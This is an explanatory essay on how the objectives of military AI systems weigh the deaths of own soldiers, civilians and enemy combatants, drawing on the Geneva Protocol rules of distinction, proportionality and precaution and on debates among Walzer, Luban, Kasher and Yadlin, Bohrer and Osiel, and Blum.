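# Whose harms count in the objectives of military and security AI systems

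## Three groups of people and the ways a system can weigh their deaths

Armed forces and security agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to search drone video for possible fighters, rank incoming missiles for interception, compare plans of attack and, in some weapons, pick and strike targets without a further human order. Every such system has an objective, which is what its builders designed it to achieve, expressed as a formula, a technical specification or a set of rules. Because what these systems recommend or do can kill people or save them, the objective also determines how much weight one person's death gets relative to another's. Developers sometimes write that weight down as a number, but more often an outsider has to infer it from a casualty limit, a procurement document, or the level of certainty at which the software labels a person a threat.

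The people at risk fall into three groups. Own forces are the soldiers and other personnel of the side that builds or uses the system, enemy combatants belong to the opposing forces, and everyone else is a civilian. The legal meanings of "combatant" and "civilian" come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Under Article 43, members of a party's armed forces are combatants and may fight, except medics and chaplains, who are protected separately. The enemy may attack combatants, but not after they surrender, fall into enemy hands or become defenceless through wounds or sickness (Article 41). Article 50 defines civilians by exclusion, and a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose their protection only while they are participating (Article 51(3)).

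Article 48, the rule of distinction, requires warring parties to tell civilians from combatants at all times and direct their operations only against military objectives, the law's term for lawful targets. A lawful target may still have civilians near it, so Article 51(5)(b), the rule of proportionality, bans an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and their property would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Under Article 57, on precautions, those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must also give warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm looks excessive. Proportionality counts only civilian losses as harm, but lawyers dispute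 how far an attacker may count its own soldiers' safety as part of the military advantage.

Several major military powers have not joined the treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Status of the Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2024), counted 174 states parties, and Andorra's accession in June 2025 makes 175. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* lists the United States, Iran and Pakistan as signatories that never ratified, and does not list Israel, India or Türkiye. China, Russia, the United Kingdom and France are parties. The three rules also apply to states outside the treaty. *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* (2025), from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy, treats them as customary international law, which binds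 states whether or not they have joined a treaty. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), in a discussion of autonomous military systems, also lists all three as requirements for each attack.

### An objective as a formula

To compare plans by calculation, a planner needs a single score for each. A general form is:

Score = V − a·O − b·C ± e·E

V is the value of the mission multiplied by its chance of success. O, C and E are the expected deaths among own forces, civilians and enemy combatants. "Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes, so an even chance of losing one soldier counts as 0.5. The weights a, b and e are the amounts by which one more expected death changes the score. The enemy term takes a plus sign if the designer treats killing enemy fighters as a goal and a minus sign if the designer treats their deaths as a harm. If only the mission's result matters, e is zero.

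Leaving a group out of the formula sets its weight at zero. *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) describes an early case. In 1950 analysts at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force, completed a study of how to bomb the Soviet Union. Their model searched more than 400,000 mixes of bombs and bombers for the one that did the most damage within a fixed budget of money and fissile material. The analysts left out the lives of aircrews because they saw no way to quantify them. The mix the model selected used large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, many of them decoys without nuclear weapons. Air Force commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious. The model favoured propeller planes partly because it left out aircrews' lives and partly because it assumed a single strike and bases only in North America.

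Changing only the weights can reverse a ranking, as a small calculation by Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) shows in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, work partly funded by the US Department of Defense. They scored the use of a hypothetical autonomous weapon in two scenarios on two attributes. "Force protection" stood for the military advantage of engaging, and "proportionality" for how far ethical considerations permitted it. The first scenario averaged 15 on force protection and 4 on proportionality; the second averaged 8 and 10. Three methods of setting the weights gave force protection a share of 0.54, 0.50 and 0.07. The first scenario ranked higher at 0.54 and 0.50 but lower at 0.07; on these figures, the ranking reverses at about 0.46.

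The data are synthetic and describe no fielded weapon. The methods based each attribute's weight on how much its scores varied across simulated runs. Akay and colleagues accept the consequence that casualties which stay high in every scenario should get less weight, because they vary little. Proportionality reached its share of 0.93 because the simulated variation departed from an expert's prior estimate, not because the expert judged it that important. Akay and colleagues argue that the decision-maker's values already enter through the scales on which the attributes are scored. But that places the moral judgement in the scales, where a reader of the final weights will not see it.

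### Weights, constraints and strict priority

If a system uses only weights, a valuable enough mission can justify any number of deaths. A constraint is a limit that a plan must satisfy whatever its score, such as no more than five expected civilian deaths. Strict priority, which mathematicians call lexicographic order, compares plans on the highest-priority harm alone and uses the next consideration only to break a tie.

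*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) sets out all three forms and explains why strict priority does not reduce to a single score. Standard expected-utility theory assumes continuity: given a good, a middling and a bad outcome, some gamble between the good and the bad is equally attractive to the middling one. If avoiding the bad outcome has strict priority, no such gamble exists, because even a minute chance of the bad outcome outweighs any lower-priority gain. Strict priority therefore differs from a very large weight. A planner who counts one civilian death as heavily as 1,000 soldiers' deaths will refuse to lose two soldiers to cut expected civilian deaths by 0.001, whereas a planner who gives civilians strict priority must accept that loss.

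Distinction is a constraint, because no amount of military advantage permits an attack on civilians as such. Proportionality is also a constraint, but its limit depends on what the attacker stands to gain. The Lieber Institute article adopts the view that proportionality "is not a balancing test", so the attacker has to avoid excessive harm but doesn't have to find the best balance. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) writes the rule as a minimum ratio of military advantage to harm. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) uses a score that weighs mission advantage against the risk of collateral damage. In its simulation, a human operator and an AI assistant plan a strike on an air-defence network in a coastal city. The score was positive for only 44% of the mission window, so the planners had to delay, abort or plan again. Both methods need numbers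 that the treaty does not supply.

Article 57(3) comes closer to strict priority. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one that can be attacked with the least danger to civilians.

### Two plans compared

Take a commander with two plans that have equal chances of success and equal enemy losses. Plan A carries an expected loss of 0.5 own soldiers and 6 civilians. Plan B carries an expected loss of 2 soldiers and 1 civilian. The mission value cancels out, and A has the higher score when

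0.5a + 6b < 2a + b, that is, when a/b > 5/1.5 ≈ 3.33.

Plan A spares 1.5 soldiers at the price of 5 civilians, so it is better only for someone who weights a soldier's life more than 3.33 times a civilian's. At equal weights B wins easily, with 3 expected deaths against 6.5. Other kinds of rule give these results:

| Rule | Plan chosen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 5 expected civilian deaths | B | A exceeds the limit |
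| Limit of 10, then fewest own losses | A | Both pass, and A loses fewer soldiers |
| Limit of 10, then weights | A or B | Both pass, and the 3.33 ratio decides |
| Strict priority for civilians | B | 1 civilian death against 6 |

Under the limit of 10, if own losses are the only remaining criterion, plan A's six civilian deaths count no more against it than one would have. A limit on expected deaths also permits attacks with a small chance of killing many civilians. An attack with a one-in-ten chance of killing 40 civilians has an expected toll of 4, which is within a limit of 5. Under strict priority, a commander who placed civilians above the mission could never attack where any civilian was at risk, because holding fire would always score better on the first criterion. Strict priority is therefore workable only for choosing among plans after someone has decided to attack.

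The proportionality rule may also allow plan B but not plan A. Suppose both plans bring the same military advantage, M, and R is the least advantage that can justify one expected civilian death. Plan B is proportionate if M is at least R, but plan A requires at least 6R, so only plan B is lawful when M is between the two. If the plans strike different targets, Article 57(3) also favours B, unless the safety of 1.5 soldiers makes A's advantage too much greater than B's to count as "similar". Australia's declaration on ratifying the Protocol, reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database, leaves room for that argument because it includes "the security of attacking forces" in military advantage.

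All this assumes a real trade-off between soldiers' and civilians' lives. A third plan with expected deaths of 0.5 soldiers and 1 civilian would be better than both A and B at any positive weights. In *Counter-Terrorism Hangover or Legal Obligation?*, published in War on the Rocks, civilian-protection specialist Sahr Muhammedally reports that critics expect stricter protection of civilians to lead to more soldiers' deaths. Muhammedally answers with research by the former US Army colonel Chris Kolenda and co-authors, who judged with high confidence that NATO's reforms to reduce civilian harm in Afghanistan did not undermine force protection.

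### Weights that nobody wrote down

The same arithmetic can be used to infer a weight from a choice. A commander who knows the figures and picks A acts as though a soldier's life were worth at least 3.33 civilian lives; picking B implies at most 3.33. One choice gives only a bound on this implied weight, but further choices can narrow the range. Suppose a commander who picked A must next choose between option C, which loses 1 soldier and 9 civilians, and option D, which loses 2 soldiers and 1 civilian. C is better only if a soldier's life is worth more than 8 civilian lives, so a commander who picks D has an implied ratio between 3.33 and 8.

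A rule implies a weight in the same way, provided that its makers knew what they were giving up. An authority that sets a limit of 5 civilian deaths, knowing that commanders will face choices like A and B, accepts 1.5 more dead soldiers to spare 5 civilians, so its implied ratio is at most 3.33. Within a single decision, though, no constant weight matches the limit, because a civilian death is given no weight up to the fifth, while a sixth rules out the option whatever its benefits.

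RAND's economists took up this reasoning after the bombing study. In 1951 Armen Alchian and colleagues wrote that choosing any of the efficient plans "implies a definite exchange ratio between lives and dollars", as Banzhaf recounts. In 1963 Jack Carlson, a former Air Force fighter pilot, tried to measure that ratio in his doctoral dissertation. The Air Force had estimated that an ejection capsule for the B-58 bomber would cost $80 million to design. Carlson added likely overruns and upkeep, assumed that the capsule would save one to three lives a year, and inferred that the Air Force valued a pilot's life at a minimum of $1.17 million to $9 million, depending on the assumptions. The Air Force's instructions on when to eject and when to try to land a damaged aircraft implied a much lower figure, $270,000. The estimates do not conflict, because each is a minimum and the Air Force might have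 been willing to pay more.

Carlson also noticed that the money bought more than lives. The capsule showed aircrews that their commanders valued them, which could raise morale, and many of the commanders were former pilots who identified with the people at risk. Choices between soldiers and civilians also involve more than the value of lives. Plan B might use up scarce guided missiles, or a government might fear the political damage from its own casualties. If B has an extra drawback of size K, plan A is the better choice whenever 1.5a + K exceeds 5b. A commander who values soldiers and civilians equally may then choose A to save missiles, and an observer who overlooks K will wrongly infer a ratio above 3.33.

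Real systems can weigh deaths in several places, often more than one at once. An identification threshold, the level of certainty at which software labels someone a threat, divides the risk of error between soldiers, who could be killed by a missed attacker, and civilians, who could be killed by a mistaken strike. A casualty limit works as shown in the table. A reward function, the formula that scores a learning system's actions in training, may contain the weights as explicit numbers. Procurement requirements and contract terms determine which harms a supplier must measure and reduce.

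The casualty estimate is easier to overlook. Suppose a commander counts one soldier's death as equal to two civilian deaths, which on the true figures favours plan B. If the estimate misses half the civilians, plan A appears to kill 3 civilians and plan B 0.5. The break-even ratio then falls from 3.33 to 1.67, so the commander picks plan A, which now also appears to be within the limit of 5.

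## Soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in the law of proportionality

The proportionality rule does not mention the attacker's own casualties, but lawyers take them into account in two ways. Some count the attackers' survival as part of the military advantage, so that an attack that is safer for them can justify more civilian deaths. Soldiers' safety also affects the duty to take feasible precautions, because a commander may decide that sending a soldier to look inside a building is too dangerous to be feasible.

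The two routes can give different answers on the same figures. In the earlier example, plan A is expected to kill 0.5 own soldiers and 6 civilians, and plan B 2 soldiers and 1 civilian. If the target is important enough to justify at most 5 civilian deaths, plan A breaks the rule. But if sparing one soldier can justify *s* further civilian deaths, plan A's limit rises to 5 + 1.5*s*, because it spares 1.5 soldiers compared with plan B. Plan A then becomes lawful once *s* reaches 0.67. In a direct comparison, a soldier's life would have to outweigh 3.33 civilian lives before plan A became the better plan. The threshold is far lower under proportionality because each plan is tested separately, so the soldiers' safety has to justify only the sixth death, rather than all five deaths that plan B would avoid.

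The duty of precaution does compare the plans, and the commander has to take plan B unless the extra danger to soldiers makes it unfeasible. Treaty protocols on mines and incendiary weapons define feasible precautions as those that are practically possible in the circumstances, "including humanitarian and military considerations". Soldiers' safety is plainly a military consideration, but the definition does not specify how much danger makes a precaution unfeasible. *Force Protection and Constant Care in the Laws of War*, an abstract from the Barcelona research institute IBEI, states that the law permits an army to minimise its own losses and requires it to minimise civilian losses, but that an army cannot do both when reducing one increases the other. Whether it chooses plan A or plan B then depends on whether it minimises its own losses or civilian losses first.

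### Soldiers' safety as a military advantage

In June 2016 the ICRC and Université Laval gathered about 20 military, academic and government experts from 16 countries in Quebec to discuss the rule. The ICRC lawyer Laurent Gisel wrote the report of the meeting, *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*. By his account, the experts generally agreed that destroying a tank that is about to shoot at one's own soldiers brings a greater advantage than destroying the same tank at another moment, so it can justify more civilian harm.

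Many of the experts refused to extend this to planned attacks. They reasoned that an army can keep its soldiers safe by not attacking, so the soldiers' safety is not something the attack achieves. Counting it would also let commanders manipulate the rule by putting more soldiers in danger to justify killing more civilians. A few experts would count soldiers' safety in every attack, with a weight that depends on the context and the soldiers' value to the operation. One would never count it, arguing that soldiers accept the risks of war on the state's behalf and cannot shift them onto civilians.

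One of the experts who would count soldiers' safety in every attack still made an exception, based on NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, in which pilots flew high to avoid anti-aircraft fire. Suppose a target justifies up to five civilian deaths. Flying low would kill five civilians and endanger the pilot, while flying high would keep the pilot safe but kill seven. The expert held that the pilot's safety could not justify the two extra deaths. This exception may leave little of the general position, since plan A and most other planned trade-offs have the same structure as the high-altitude attack. Gisel sets out a better explanation for the exception, from the lawyer Robin Geiss. Geiss argues that the safer method has an advantage only by comparison with a riskier attack that may never take place, so the advantage is too hypothetical to be "concrete and direct".

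The experts also discussed a case in which an enemy commander is in a command post on the ground floor of a building with 20 to 30 civilians inside. The attackers have ruled out a precision-guided bomb because it would cause excessive harm, and have sent special forces instead. On the way, the troops realise that the enemy knows they are coming. Several experts said this new danger to the troops would not make the bomb lawful, and nobody disagreed. Calling off the ground operation would save the troops with or without the bombing.

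Experts also disagreed about soldiers who have no way out. In another scenario, two snipers surrounded by civilians fire on four fighters, who expect to kill between one and six civilians if they shoot back. A few experts said that the fighters must take cover where they can if returning fire would be disproportionate. Others thought that fighters under effective fire could shoot back without a proper assessment if there was no time for one. Some experts held that the law forbids a disproportionate attack even when it is a soldier's only way to survive, while others thought it unrealistic to expect soldiers to die without defending themselves. Planning software that followed the more common view would therefore need information about the tactical situation. It could count soldiers' safety as part of the military advantage when troops are under attack, but not when a headquarters is choosing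 among methods for a planned strike.

States have not settled the matter. Australia and New Zealand both declared on ratifying Additional Protocol I that military advantage includes the security of attacking forces, but neither said how much that security counts. Some of the Quebec experts would let those two countries, and states outside the Protocol, count it even in planned attacks. Britain's 2004 manual, quoted in *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels* (Bohrer and Osiel, 2013), says that proportionality "does not itself require the attacker to accept increased risk". That is true in that an army can always refrain from attacking, but as Gisel points out, if the method that is safer for its soldiers would cause excessive civilian harm, the army has to accept more risk or give up the attack.

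The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* allows commanders to treat added danger to their own forces as a reason to judge a precaution infeasible. Israel's Supreme Court similarly held in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings that the army should arrest a suspected militant where it can, but need not do so if the arrest would put soldiers' lives at too great a risk. Neither position sets a ratio for weighing soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. Geiss (2012) notes in *The Principle of Proportionality* that a committee that reviewed the Kosovo bombing for the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal in 2000 listed the extent of a commander's duty to expose troops to danger among the questions still unresolved.

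Several experts in Quebec would count the civilians whom an attack saves as part of its military advantage. Otherwise, they argued, an attack on a low-ranking fighter about to commit a massacre could be unlawful even if it endangered far fewer people than it saved. A few doubted that saving civilians is a *military* advantage, and warned against weighing the lives of a state's own civilians against those of the enemy's. They found it inconceivable that stopping an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001 could justify 3,000 to 4,000 incidental deaths, though a one-for-one count might permit them.

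### Who should bear the risk

Philosophers have argued more directly about how to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. In 2005 Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher who had helped the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) write its codes of ethics, and Major General Amos Yadlin proposed rules for fighting terrorism that ranked the people a state must protect. They put the state's own civilians and anyone else in territory under its effective control first, its soldiers second, and civilians outside its control last. They reasoned that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, and that the state needs a justification for endangering that citizen. In their view, defending other citizens is a justification, but protecting a terrorist's neighbours in territory the state doesn't control is not, because the state isn't responsible for the terrorist's presence among them. According to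 Bohrer and Osiel, Kasher applied this reasoning to a building that holds both terrorists and civilians, and concluded that the army should strike from the air even though more civilians will die than if soldiers went in.

Outside territory the state controls, Kasher and Yadlin would choose plan A, provided it passed the proportionality test. They give soldiers' lives strict priority over civilians' there, so they would choose A even if it reduced the expected number of soldiers killed by only 0.01. Bohrer and Osiel observe that the two never consider a different answer for cases where the added risk to soldiers is slight. Inside territory the state controls, Kasher and Yadlin rank civilians first and would choose plan B. In a 2009 exchange in The New York Review of Books, they went further and said that such territory calls for police action, in which no collateral damage is legitimate.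 This would rule out both plans.

Their main opponents in that exchange were the philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer. *Bombing civilians* (Rocker, 2009) quotes their proposed rule that an army should fight among foreign civilians as carefully as if they were its own. They defended it with imaginary cases in which the Lebanese group Hezbollah has seized a kibbutz and the IDF must retake it. The civilians inside are, in turn, Israelis, foreign supporters of Israel, foreign protesters against Israel, and Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah has brought in as human shields. Margalit and Walzer argued that soldiers should surely take risks to spare the Israelis. If the supporters deserve the same care, so do the protesters, since political opinions don't affect what soldiers owe a civilian, and the villagers differ from the protesters only in nationality. They concluded that what matters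 is whether a person is a combatant. Soldiers have the training and weapons to injure others and to protect themselves, so they should not pass their risks to people who have neither.

Kasher and Yadlin called the cases a straw man, because a kibbutz in Israel is under Israeli control. Margalit and Walzer answered that an army with effective control of a place would have no need to attack it. This reply seriously weakens the ranking, because if only legal jurisdiction separates the kibbutz from a town in Gaza, effective control no longer explains why soldiers' duties differ in the two places.

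The two sides also disagreed about what it means to accept a cost. Kasher and Yadlin agreed that an army must try to reduce harm to civilians, and pointed to leaflets and more than 150,000 warning calls during the Gaza war of 2008–09. But they said that "cost" need not mean danger to soldiers. Margalit and Walzer replied by citing Vietnam, where US forces warned people to leave areas that then became "free fire zones". Some people always stayed because they were old or sick, were caring for someone who was, feared looting or had nowhere to go. Finding out who has stayed usually puts soldiers at risk.

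Avineri, an Israeli political scientist, objected on more practical grounds that no army treats the enemy's population as it treats its own, and no elected leader would promise to. Margalit and Walzer narrowed their claim in response. They said that a state owes its own citizens protection from every attacker, health care and schooling, and owes foreigners none of these. But in their view, when its own forces endanger innocent people of any nationality, the state must take measures to reduce that danger. This rule sets only the minimum that soldiers owe everyone, so they may still choose to take heroic risks for their compatriots.

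Margalit and Walzer would choose plan B unless its risks were suicidal or made the mission nearly impossible. They refuse to put a number on the duty. A later article, *Proportionality and Responsibility* (Walzer, 2020), describes two similar choices. In the first, an army has an acceptable plan, and a junior officer suggests another that is safer for the soldiers and more dangerous for civilians, though still proportionate. Walzer would reject it. In the second, another officer suggests a plan that greatly reduces the danger to civilians and slightly increases the danger to soldiers. Walzer thinks the army should probably accept it, but finds this answer harder to give.

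On that reasoning, it matters which plan came first. If the army starts with plan B, moving to A shifts risk onto civilians, and Walzer would object. If it starts with A, moving to B quadruples the expected number of soldiers' deaths, which is not a slight increase. A weighted score misses this difference because it gives A and B the same values whichever comes first. Walzer concedes that in combat nobody knows which plan is the baseline.

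### One life for one life

The legal philosopher David Luban reaches much the same practical conclusion from the premise that all lives have equal worth. In *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (2011), he proposes a "risk transfer ratio", which is the extra risk that a tactic safer for soldiers imposes on civilians, divided by the risk it spares soldiers. On that premise, the ratio should not exceed 1. For plan A compared with plan B, it is 5 to 1.5, or 3.33. Plan A would be acceptable only if it killed no more than 2.5 civilians, which is the one plan B would also kill plus 1.5 to match the soldiers spared.

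Luban illustrates the ratio with Frank Richards, a British soldier of the First World War who had to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. Richards shouted a warning first so that civilians could come out. In Luban's imaginary odds, the warning gives Richards a 50% chance of injury if Germans are inside, while any civilians inside are certain to be injured if he stays silent. When only one occupied cellar in ten holds Germans, the warning exposes Richards to an average risk of 5%, and Luban puts the ratio at 20 to 1. That figure averages Richards's risk over all the occupied cellars but doesn't do the same for the civilians' risk. Including the 90% chance that civilians are inside changes the ratio to 18 to 1 if each civilian cellar holds one person, and 72 to 1 if each holds a family of four.

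Given the same odds, the moral weight placed on Richards's life relative to a civilian's determines when he should shout. With one civilian to a cellar and a limit of one for one, he should shout unless more than two-thirds of the cellars hold Germans. With families of four, that threshold rises to almost nine-tenths. It would be lower for someone who valued Richards's life more highly.

Luban argues that soldiers should often accept more risk than they spare civilians, so that the acceptable ratio falls below 1. Soldiers create the danger, as a company does when it uses explosives, so they should bear more of it than bystanders who had no part in the decision. Taking risks for others is also part of their profession, as it is for firefighters. But the size of the risk matters as well as the ratio. Luban thinks a 50% chance of death or injury would be too much to demand of Richards, but 5%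 might not be.

One objection is that conscripts never chose the profession. A letter in The New York Review of Books drew this contrast between the IDF and the professional US forces in Afghanistan and Iraq. But Kasher and Yadlin expect conscripts to risk their lives for Israeli civilians, so conscription alone cannot explain why they would owe nothing similar to foreign civilians.

Bohrer and Osiel object that Luban leaves out soldiers' military usefulness. In their example, an enemy plans to assassinate a country's chief of staff, and only a pre-emptive attack can prevent it. They doubt that anyone would forbid the attack because it would kill two foreign civilians to save one officer. Ordinary soldiers also vary in usefulness, since a platoon that will have to fight again the same day matters more to the campaign than one that won't. Luban had anticipated this argument and called it double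 counting. He argues that a soldier's status as a military asset allows the army to sacrifice the soldier's life for victory, so it cannot also make that life worth more than a civilian's. Bohrer and Osiel answer that a soldier has value both as a person and as a means of winning, and that only the second kind of value changes from one mission to another.

If a soldier's life has the same value in itself as a civilian's, their approach favours plan A only when each soldier's usefulness is worth a further 2.33 civilian lives. The chief of staff example is weak support for giving soldiers that much extra weight, because the attack in it exists to stop an assassination, which is close to the defensive cases in which most of the Quebec experts already counted soldiers' safety. The example does not show that an army may choose a deadlier method for a planned attack to protect ordinary troops.

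Bohrer and Osiel are more convincing on the facts of combat. The enemy deliberately hunts soldiers, who cannot simply flee as civilians may. Luban, by contrast, assumes that professional soldiers, with their armour, training and medical support, are nearly always safer than the civilians around them, so that close combat adds little to their risk compared with what it spares civilians. The ratio between these two changes in risk, the risk transfer ratio, therefore has to be estimated for each operation. Casualty totals aren't enough to work it out, because they don't show how many soldiers and civilians would have died under different tactics. For example, the philosopher McMahan calculated that in the 2008–09 Gaza war, more than 100 Palestinian civilians probably died for every Israeli combatant killed by Palestinian fighters, but this figure covers only the tactics actually used.

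### Different levels of command

Bohrer and Osiel argue more broadly that the debate wrongly looks for one answer at every level of command. They describe a government deciding how to respond to border attacks, a divisional commander choosing between bombing a town and taking it house by house, and a company that wants to rescue a captured soldier from a house where an elderly couple is trapped. They argue that each of the three philosophical positions suits one of these levels better than the other two positions do. A government deciding whether and how to go to war may consider broad matters such as how many casualties the public will tolerate, but commanders of individual operations may count only concrete and direct advantages.

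Luban argues that public opinion should have no weight, because otherwise a country could escape part of its duty to fight well by being less willing to fight. Bohrer and Osiel reply that this settles the question for individual attacks but not for the decision to go to war. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a government that chooses an air campaign to avoid casualties has already decided much of the balance between soldiers and civilians in the attacks that follow. Software can have the same effect when a headquarters sets a weight or a limit once for a whole campaign and the program applies it to every strike.

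A commander can also spare both soldiers and civilians by accepting a greater chance that the mission will fail. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Risk, Military Ethics and Irregular Warfare* (2011) gives an example from Afghanistan. A US patrol under heavy fire asked for artillery, but headquarters refused because civilians were near. The patrol then asked for smoke shells to hide its withdrawal. The gunners had to aim them a kilometre away, again to avoid hitting civilians, so the smoke did not hide the patrol. In the scoring formula, refusing the artillery reduced the mission's chance of success and left the soldiers in danger.

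The wider evidence from Afghanistan is less clear. Bohrer and Osiel write that NATO's turn away from heavy air support in 2009 increased military casualties. But they cite only a correlation, and the number of US troops in the country rose steeply over the same period. Kolenda and co-authors, by contrast, judge that NATO's civilian-protection reforms did not undermine force protection. The stricter rules also don't show how much NATO valued Afghan lives for their own sake because, as Walzer notes, they probably served the campaign for "hearts and minds", in which civilian deaths damaged the mission itself.

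### When only a machine is at risk

Replacing the soldiers in plans A and B with machines removes the expected military deaths from both. Plan B then saves five more civilians than plan A but loses 1.5 more machines, so plan A is better only for someone who values one machine above 3.33 civilian lives.

The philosophical positions are much closer when the risk falls on a machine instead of a soldier. Kasher and Yadlin rank soldiers above foreign civilians because soldiers are citizens with a right to life, which a machine does not have. They also accept that an army should take losses to protect bystanders if those losses do not endanger its troops, and a lost drone is that kind of loss. For Luban, shifting danger from a machine to civilians exceeds any limit on transferring risk, because it spares no soldier. Margalit and Walzer would have even less reason to excuse a failure to look more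 closely. Under Bohrer and Osiel's argument, only the machine's military usefulness could be weighed against civilian lives.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made a similar case in *Governing Lethal Behavior* (2007). A frightened soldier who waits to identify an approaching figure may die, but a robot has no need to protect itself when the identification is uncertain. It can hold fire, move closer or let itself be destroyed. According to Gisel, some of the Quebec experts likewise expected safer soldiers to be less likely to react in ways that harm civilians. Whether a robot behaves as Arkin hoped depends on its objective, because if the designer penalises the loss of the machine heavily enough, the robot will have a reason to fire before the identification is certain.

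There are legal and practical arguments for some such penalty. The lawyer Michael Schmitt, whom Geiss quotes, regards the survival of "personnel and equipment" as relevant to military advantage. One expert in Quebec would count keeping equipment out of enemy hands when an army is defending a unit or a base. Machines are expensive, and losing one can leave troops without surveillance or covering fire later. But the commander should estimate that danger too. If each lost machine leads on average to 0.1 additional soldiers' deaths, saving 1.5 machines under plan A prevents an average of 0.15 deaths. The commander would have to value a soldier's life at more than 33 civilian lives to prefer plan A.

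The argument for waiting to fire is weaker when the machine is protecting people elsewhere. On 29 August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The drone's crew were in no danger, but US forces had mistaken an aid worker's car for a car bomb and feared an attack on the troops at the airport, where a bombing had killed 13 US service members three days earlier. In such a case protecting soldiers is still a reason to fire early, but how strong a reason depends on how likely the threat is to be real and how soon it would reach them.

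Earlier data also count against the assumption that removing the pilot is enough to protect civilians. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation, studied air strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. He reported in 2013 that drone strikes were about ten times as likely as strikes by crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties. The figure covers one year of one war and does not isolate the effect of removing the pilot. Lewis and the civilian-protection advocate Sarah Holewinski gave gaps in drone crews' training as one possible reason, and better training could close those gaps.

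Safer technology may also change what armies regard as an acceptable risk. The German lawyer Stefan Oeter, quoted by Geiss, expects that the more ways an army has to protect its soldiers, the more civilian harm it will consider justified to protect them. Once a drone is available, sending soldiers to check a building can look like an unnecessary risk, even if soldiers would see more. Critics add that governments will go to war too readily if their own soldiers are safe. An article on Lawfare, a US website on national security law, rejects this argument as "illegitimate hostage-taking", because it would mean withholding technology that spares civilians and soldiers in order to keep political leaders under pressure.

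In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), the legal scholar Paul Kahn argued that soldiers are morally permitted to kill one another because each side threatens the other. When one side faces no danger, that justification weakens, and that side's use of force begins to resemble policing, in which officers may not kill people merely for belonging to an opposing group. The law of war instead makes enemy soldiers lawful targets because of their status, whether or not they threaten the attacker. But if Kahn's moral argument is right, a force that risks only machines would need a reason to kill enemy soldiers as well as a reason to endanger civilians.

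## Whether the deaths of enemy combatants count at all

Plans A and B had equal enemy losses, so those losses did not affect the comparison. Under the proportionality rule, they would not have counted as harm even if plan A had killed ten times as many enemy soldiers, because the rule counts only civilian losses. Blum (2010), in *The Dispensable Lives of Soldiers*, notes that the statute of the International Criminal Court contains no crime of killing too many combatants. Armies generally count enemy deaths as part of the military advantage, so these deaths help to justify civilian ones. The enemy term in the scoring formula is therefore either zero or positive.

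Blum, a law professor at Harvard, describes the law as a trade that gives up soldiers' lives to protect civilians' lives. The enemy may not prosecute soldiers merely for fighting, but may kill them at almost any time. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, an object is a lawful target only if it contributes to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. An attacker need not apply any such test to a soldier. In Blum's example, a tank on display at the Smithsonian is not a lawful target, but a soldier working there as an exhibition guide is.

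The main exception protects soldiers who have surrendered, been captured or been disabled by injury, and armies may not refuse to take prisoners. Article 42 also protects aircrew who parachute from an aircraft in distress, even over their own territory, where they could soon be flying again. Article 35 bans weapons and methods that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and specific treaties outlaw poison and expanding bullets. These bans don't limit how many soldiers an army may kill.

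Software that applied all these rules could still treat ten enemy deaths and a hundred as equal. In *When you have to shoot, shoot!* (International Review of the Red Cross, 2024), Rosenzweig imagines two targets of the same military value. Attacking either would kill ten civilians, along with ten special forces soldiers at the first target or 100 drone operators at the second. Existing law gives the attacker no reason to prefer the first.

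### The naked soldier

Walzer tested the rule in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) on a case from the memoirs of the writer Robert Graves, in which a soldier is bathing, naked and unarmed, within range of the enemy. Walzer concluded uneasily that the enemy may shoot him, because he has allowed himself "to be made into a dangerous man" and soldiers as a class are dangerous, even though he threatens nobody at that moment. The law also permits shooting him and, by Blum's account, attacking soldiers who are asleep or retreating, and probably those at home on leave. The attacker has no duty to warn them or invite them to surrender.

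In 1993, during the Bosnian war, Bosnian Serb forces shelled a football match between off-duty soldiers in a Sarajevo neighbourhood, with about 200 people watching. Applying the rule, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal found the attack criminal because of the expected harm to the spectators, and saw no violation in the targeting of the players. By that reasoning, shelling the players would have been lawful if there had been no spectators.

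The rule also covers much larger attacks. In February 1991, US aircraft struck a column of Iraqi troops retreating from Kuwait along what reporters called the "Highway of Death", killing an estimated 400. The Iraqis had not surrendered, so they remained lawful targets. Blum writes that pictures of the attack caused such an outcry that US leaders had to end the campaign soon afterwards.

### Judging soldiers by the threat they pose

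Blum would keep the presumption that soldiers are targets but allow evidence to rebut it, just as civilians lose their immunity while they take part in the fighting. An attacker who has reason to believe that a soldier poses little or no threat would have to hold fire. The soldier's role matters, so cooks, military lawyers and bandsmen would usually be safe. Time and place matter too, since a soldier bathing beside a guard post is more dangerous than one bathing in a distant lake. Blum would also require attackers to capture or disable soldiers rather than kill them wherever feasible.

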